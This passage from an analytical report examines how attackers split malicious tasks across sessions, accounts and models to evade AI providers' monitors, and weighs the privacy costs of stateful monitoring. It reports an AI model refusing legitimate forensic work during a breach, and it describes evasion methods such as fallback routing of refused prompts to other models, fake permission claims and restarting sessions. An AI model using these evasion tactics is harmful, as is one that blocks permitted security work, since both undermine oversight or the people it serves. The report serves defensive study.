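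Attackers sometimes describe the whole scheme themselves. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude for price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". The same person also had Claude write briefings for a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who posted political content under false identities and asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. Organisations need plans, handovers and progress reports, and one of these may reveal more to a monitor than dozens of separate tasks. An attacker who works alone, or writes the reports without AI, doesn't leave this evidence.

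### Moving between models

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be carried out by a military institute, would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier, a local monitor, blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic's staff investigated further because of the subject and the institute's involvement.

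Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Claude had written much of the later code for this fallback, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The platform also reached Claude through a service that retained no data, so the records a stateful monitor needs weren't available. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer regained access within days. The company doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

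A single blocked request led investigators to a network they might otherwise have missed. But Anthropic found the fallback only because the developer used Claude to build it. Any surviving record of the other model's answers would be with another company.

Attackers also combine models for practical reasons. A Chinese studio that Anthropic investigated ran more than 20 dating apps whose customers believed they were talking to real people. Claude wrote the messages for over 4,700 invented personas, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model edited profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The studio seems to have divided the work according to what each model did well, but this made the scheme about as hard for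 any one company's monitor to detect as if the studio had divided the work to hide it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. Its 2025 report of the same name describes how an operation, probably Russian in origin, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that "appeared to be intended" for other models. OpenAI can't confirm this because it doesn't see what happens to a prompt that someone copies elsewhere.

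Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations respond to break-ins. Responders start from the victim, so they can find an attack regardless of whose model helped with it, although the victim's systems may not show that a model was involved. One group in the report, UNC2814, had a model play a security expert, which is a false pretext like the claims in the Talos logs, not a case of splitting.

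### Evasion or ordinary working practice

Large projects get divided even when no one is hiding anything. Software teams assign parts to different people, and agent programs hand parts to sub-agents because a model can read only so much at once. One person in the Talos logs, apparently a legitimate bug hunter, used an assistant in separate stages for exploration, testing and reporting. This looks much like a staged attack, except that the person had a list of systems the owner had agreed to let outsiders test.

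Intent is easier to infer when the splitting follows a refusal, as it did with the Iranian attacker with 16 organisations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking operators who asked ChatGPT for step-by-step coding help after it had blocked direct requests for malware. The Axios report also mentions hackers who opened new sessions partway through a task to get past restrictions.

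The same group can split work both to organize it and to hide its purpose. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It had one instance write code, another do research and a third review the code, as the head of a small engineering team might. Anthropic also found that the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over several sessions so that none revealed the full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

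In the espionage campaign, the attackers' false identity shows that they wanted to mislead Claude, but they would probably have needed sub-agents anyway to attack many targets at once. A local monitor misses the same evidence whether attackers split the work to hide its purpose or to reach more targets. The motive matters more for false alarms, because if honest teams also divide their work among many agents and sessions, a monitor can't treat the division itself as suspicious and has to identify what the pieces are for.

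### Campaigns that nobody counts

AI companies can describe only the misuse they find, and they publish only some of that. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Such cases can show that a method exists, but not how common it is.

The larger dataset has a selection problem too. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from a larger group of banned ones because they knew enough about each to list its techniques. An account that contributed one innocent-looking piece to a campaign would be unlikely to qualify, even if Anthropic had banned it. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

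The Talos logs have a different bias, since they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. These people may also disguise their requests less carefully, which could partly explain why simple claims of permission appear so often. The records are also incomplete. Talos recovered conversations about server maintenance by the operator of a network that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but nothing that connected AI to the mining software.

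Commercial interests could influence which cases companies publish and how they describe them. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the September report, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. An AI company has more reason to publish a case in which it caught a serious attacker than one in which it noticed nothing until the damage was done. Outsiders mostly can't check these reports, because the companies hold the records of the conversations.

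No company publishes the number of campaigns it missed, and none could know it exactly, but tips from outside give some indication. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report this way. Outside investigators tipped it off to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI to a Kenyan one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a network in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. The companies' own monitors might have found these operations later.

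Recovered logs could provide a rough estimate of recall, the share of attackers a company catches. Suppose Talos had logs from 40 attackers who used one company's model, and the company had already banned ten of them. That would suggest a recall of 25% for attackers of this kind. The figure would probably be too high for attackers in general, because people who expose their own logs are likely to be easier to catch. The Talos report includes no such comparison, but Cisco and the AI companies could make one by matching the logs against lists of banned accounts.

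### How real attackers differ from simulated ones

The experiments of Jones and colleagues and Brown and colleagues assumed that an attacker has both a strong model and a weaker or less guarded one. The cases support this assumption. The virology platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A Chinese developer of software for planning attacks on air defences ran a private model alongside Claude. In the Talos logs, an attacker who targeted cryptocurrency apps gave up on a model that refused and switched to one without safeguards, which completed the work. This attacker replaced one model with another instead of combining them, so the first model's refusals delayed the attacker but didn't prevent the harm.

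None of the reports measures uplift as those experiments did. The closest is Anthropic's estimate that its weakest models gave a researcher working on bird flu in mammals mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The company's classifiers had restricted the researcher to those models.

DecompBench erased the conversation after every piece, but real attackers often restore the earlier context themselves. Chinese-speaking hackers in the Anthropic report saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions, then started each new session with the context they had built up during the campaign. If an attacker gives those files to the model, a monitor can read them too. The espionage group's program kept more of this information outside the model, which is closer to DecompBench's setup.

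The reported campaigns are also much larger than the simulated ones. In the clustering tests, each attack took only a few conversations, while the espionage group sent thousands of requests and the dating studio's personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. More activity gives a stateful monitor more to match. But size may be why these campaigns were discovered, and someone who needs only six answers from a model leaves far less evidence.

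False claims of permission play a larger part in the real cases than in most of the splitting experiments, although the red team that tested the clustering monitor did plant fake approvals. In the Talos logs, a sentence claiming ownership was often enough. A monitor that joins the pieces of a task may therefore still be unable to tell whether it is harmful. Even when seen in full, a penetration test, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, looks very much like an attack, and the monitor usually can't verify the permission that distinguishes the two.

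No case in these reports resembles the hardest attack in the experiments, which Sun and colleagues studied. In that attack, every piece is identical to something honest users request, and nothing connects the accounts. Most of the attackers in the reports reused instructions, made openly suspicious requests or wrote down what they were doing. Real attackers may rarely need to be as careful as the attack in the experiments requires, but the reports would look the same if some were that careful and nobody had caught them.

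## What wider monitoring costs in privacy, false alarms and coordination

A provider can compare today's request with last month's only if it has kept last month's. How much it keeps depends on the product, the contract and, since June 2026, how capable the model is.

### How long conversations stay on record

When a consumer-plan user deletes a chat with Claude, Anthropic erases it from its storage within 30 days. If a classifier has flagged the chat for breaking the rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI logs developers' traffic for up to 30 days by default. For most of Google's own models, Google Cloud logs prompts for abuse monitoring only if a classifier finds something suspicious, and it exempts customers who have signed a master agreement.

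| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 2 years (scores up to 7) |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, business default | At least 30 days | Longer if under investigation |
| OpenAI's developer interface | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | No abuse log | Up to 90 days |
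| Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and newer GPT models on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

Companies with confidential data often sign a zero data retention contract, under which the provider discards prompts and replies after processing them. Even under these contracts, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse so that a person can review them. Features that need storage, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, aren't eligible for zero retention. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm.

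Until recently, a zero-retention contract also ruled out stateful monitoring. The safety systems compatible with these contracts judge each interaction separately, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company expected the change to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow.

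In August, OpenAI took another route with Private Safety Processing, which automatically compares related requests while the customer holds either the stored text or the keys that decrypt it. Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and began offering eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system is ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed that offer after Fable 5.2 was released in November. Real-time classifiers cover these customers' traffic, but Anthropic doesn't keep the 30-day record that it called essential in an August risk report.

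### Finding patterns without reading the conversations

Even 30 days of traffic is far more than a company's staff could read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in it automatically:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out names and other private details.
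2. An embedding model and a clustering program group similar answers, much as the clustering monitor groups requests.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The software arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy of broader and narrower topics.
5. Analysts browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by language, growth or how often a safety classifier raised a flag.

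To protect users' privacy, Clio also discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model deletes summaries that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained after the final step. Running the system over 100,000 conversations cost only about $49.

But when Anthropic looks for misuse, it turns off both safeguards and allows a small number of authorised staff to trace the results back to accounts. It has to, because a rule that hides small groups would also hide small campaigns. The privacy test results therefore apply to a different version of Clio from the one Anthropic uses for enforcement.

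The enforcement version of Clio found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to find false alarms from its classifiers, which had been flagging job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Tamkin and colleagues treat the groups Clio finds as leads for people to check, and don't ban anyone automatically. They acknowledge that Clio can't find a single rare case of extreme misuse and may miss harm spread over requests to different models.

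Google researchers have since built a version with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, add noise to the centres of the groups, their sizes and the counts of keywords in each. The model that writes the summaries sees only the keywords. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two collections that differ by one conversation, $M$ the whole system and $E$ any set of possible outputs. Differential privacy then requires

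$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, adding one conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The guarantee applies to single conversations, so it is weaker for someone who has hundreds. It also limits what a safety team can learn, because a summary that barely changes when one conversation is removed can show that a kind of misuse is common but can't identify the person responsible.

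Clio has no such guarantee, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data and couldn't identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that the audit didn't consider outsiders who add their own conversations to influence the summaries. They can do this because Clio, like the clustering monitor, has to read text that attackers can write. In tests on a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats, an attacker who knew only a patient's age, gender and one symptom recovered the patient's disease in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked on fewer chats when the collection was larger.

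### The objection to keeping records at all

The main privacy objection is that stored records attract people outside the company who want to use them, and better controls on staff don't address that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, points out that people ask chatbots how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. If a company stores such conversations, police and private litigants will eventually ask for them. Police have already used "keyword" warrants to make search companies identify everyone who typed a particular phrase. A database that groups conversations by topic and links them to accounts would make that kind of search much easier.

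In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright case, and within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*. The users weren't parties to the case. It is unclear when a company must report a conversation to the police. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more lawsuits over that question, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

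False alarms strengthen the objection. In the earlier example of a service with a million harmless conversations, the monitor wrongly refused more than 200 of them for every campaign it caught. If a real monitor has a similar ratio, most of the conversations it flags belong to innocent people, and providers keep flagged conversations longest. People who know this, including those who most need an answer, may stop asking about sensitive subjects.

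EFF wants companies to hold less data, fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a legal demand, and publish how many demands they receive.

### What the providers offer in return

The providers reply that some attacks can't be detected any other way. Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Tests of stateful monitors support the general point: monitors with almost any memory across sessions caught more attacks than those with none. The tests don't show that 30 days is the right period, and neither company's announcement includes a count of the attacks caught with longer records.

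Providers also limit who can read the records. At Anthropic, nobody can read the retained business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after a flag, and the system records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. The newer systems restrict access further. OpenAI will receive only the type of activity and its severity, even for flagged content. A provider that doesn't hold the text, or can't decrypt it, also can't give a court a readable copy, though the court could still seek one from the customer.

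This protection can weaken detection. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alerts go to the customer's own staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. That suits a bank when an employee misuses an account or a criminal steals a password, but if the customer is running the scheme, the alert goes to the culprit. OpenAI's version keeps a signal that OpenAI can act on. OpenAI says it built the system partly because attackers coordinate across accounts, but doesn't say in the announcement whether the system can compare text held by different customers.

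The new systems are also for businesses. OpenAI's system doesn't cover its consumer plans, and Anthropic's June change left consumer plans as they were because the company already retained those chats. So the person in EFF's example, who asks a chatbot about an abusive partner, gets none of the new protection.

### People whose work resembles misuse

Security staff study malicious software and biologists study dangerous viruses, so their honest questions resemble an attacker's. Biological knowledge that can help an attacker can also help someone develop a vaccine. Anthropic's September threat report says that in biology "it is often difficult to distinguish" beneficial uses from harmful ones, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* quotes that passage to describe the central problem.

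Safeguards that affect few sessions overall can still affect a small group of users in most of theirs. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that its safeguards sent queries about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Suppose the true figure was 4%, everyone had the same number of sessions, and all the affected sessions came from the 5% of users who worked in those fields. Those specialists would have queries sent to the older model in 80% of their sessions.

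A refusal can do the most damage during an emergency. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main cloud model its staff used refused to analyse forensic data from the breach, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos. Talos calls this the "safety penalty" and argues that it gives attackers an advantage, since they can use models without restrictions. But attackers' logs that Talos recovered in August show that many still use guarded models and have to argue with them. The Talos newsletter doesn't say how long the delay at Hugging Face lasted or whether the model or a separate monitor was responsible.

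More context might have helped Hugging Face. A monitor that checks a single request finds only malicious code, but the account's history might show that a security team is investigating an intrusion. Linking requests can therefore reduce false alarms as well as cause them, but only if the monitor uses the history to clear people as well as flag them.

Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and consider a fallback that sends refused prompts to an unrestricted model on their own machines. The virology platform that Anthropic banned in 2026 had a similar fallback to a competitor's model. The two look alike to the provider that refused the request, because it sees nothing after the refusal.

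### Verified access

Providers increasingly respond by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for hacking and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Those eligible at the June launch were the US government, approved biology researchers and the partners in Project Glasswing, in which companies test Anthropic's models against their own systems. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program for its less powerful models. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individuals qualify by verifying their identity.

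Verified users get fewer refusals but are often monitored more. On Google Cloud, most use of Claude Opus and Sonnet falls outside the strict logging rules, but customers who use recent versions within the Cyber Verification Program must accept that every prompt and reply is logged for up to 30 days. Someone with the authority to bind the organisation must agree first. Google applies similar logging to a version of Gemini 4 Argon that is more permissive about cybersecurity.

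Verifying users gives a provider evidence that it can't get from reading their requests. In the hardest attack in the experiments, honest users and the attacker sent identical requests, so a provider could tell them apart only by knowing something about the people. Verification also addresses Willing's complaint in *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (2026) that frontier AI has almost no infrastructure for checking identity.

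Verifying a user's identity doesn't show that a particular job is legitimate. A licensed security tester can attack a system whose owner never agreed to the test, and an employee who passed every check can steal from their employer. Verified accounts also become more valuable to thieves, and Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. Partner programmes favour large organisations that already have a relationship with the provider. An independent bug hunter or a laboratory in a poor country may have an equally good reason for access but no one to vouch for them. Linking stored conversations to a verified name also makes those records more sensitive.

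### What one company can tell another

Even perfect records at one company don't show what a user did with a competitor's model, and several of the attackers in the threat reports used models from more than one company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in models and safeguards, threats to them, and capabilities that cause concern. A member might use the agreement to warn others about a new jailbreak or a group of attackers, but it doesn't give members a shared record of what each user asked.

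Companies also share findings case by case. Anthropic says it passed intelligence from its September cases to authorities and industry partners "when appropriate". Cloud hosting links companies more closely. Customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google Cloud must allow Google to share their prompts and the replies with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. This combines what two companies can see of the same traffic, which is easier than combining traffic to two rival models.

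Sharing of this kind works best after someone has become suspicious. If a user asks one company three innocuous questions and another company three more, neither has anything to report. To catch that user, the companies would have to compare ordinary traffic, either by pooling data about everyone or by using a method that reveals only the matches. No provider has a log of what someone asks a downloaded model, and Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default even for the open models it hosts.

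Governments have mostly asked for reports of serious events. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre where companies could share information about AI security threats. American providers must already report apparent child sexual abuse material. A single image can be enough to trigger that report, but there is no comparable trigger for a question that is harmless on its own and may cover one-sixth of a weapon design.

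The law also limits what companies can share voluntarily. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when services that carry or store the public's communications may disclose their contents, with exceptions for emergencies. Lawyers disagree about how it applies to chatbots. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of hacking, but they must first remove personal information they know to be unrelated to the threat. Congress wrote it for data such as malicious files and internet addresses, and it fits a biology conversation less well. European data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data, and competitors who agree on which customers to refuse may also violate antitrust law.

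### How banks handle split payments

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it must add together transactions it knows one person made on the same day. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report. Splitting deposits to avoid a report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Banks must also report suspicious patterns below the threshold.

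AI monitoring lacks three features of this system. Banks have to identify their customers, so each deposit has a name attached. Their reports go to one government agency, which can connect accounts at different banks, and a 2001 law lets banks share suspicions with one another directly. Most importantly, two deposits of $6,000 make $12,000 whatever the customer intends, but nobody can say how two chemistry answers add up without knowing what the user wants to make and what they already know. The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues was an attempt at a unit for adding up answers, but a provider can't calculate it for a human user.

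The banking rules have also hurt innocent people. US tax investigators seized money from small businesses that had earned it legally but kept depositing amounts under $10,000. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. If suspicion rests on a pattern alone, some people will fit the pattern for ordinary reasons, even when the law sets a specific dollar threshold.

### Watching users or protecting targets

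Supporters of identity checks and linking have the strongest argument where a single successful attack would be catastrophic and the victims can't defend themselves. Nobody can patch a population against a new virus the way a company patches its software. A provider may also be the only organisation that sees an attacker's early questions, and verification could let it refuse unverified users without blocking vaccine researchers.

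The alternative to wider monitoring is stronger for hacking and fraud. A company can fix its software, restrict what each employee's agent can reach, and watch its own systems, where the pieces of an attack have to come together. These defences work even when the attacker uses a downloaded model or several providers, and they don't require anyone to store users' medical questions. EFF wants laws that limit how much personal data companies collect and keep.

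Defences at the target have drawbacks too. Small organisations often can't afford them, and the victims of the dating-app scheme had no security department. Workplace monitoring also records what people do, although an employee's actions in a company database are usually less private than their conversations with a chatbot. As open models improve, the balance will shift towards defences at the target, because providers' records won't cover the tasks that open models can do without help.
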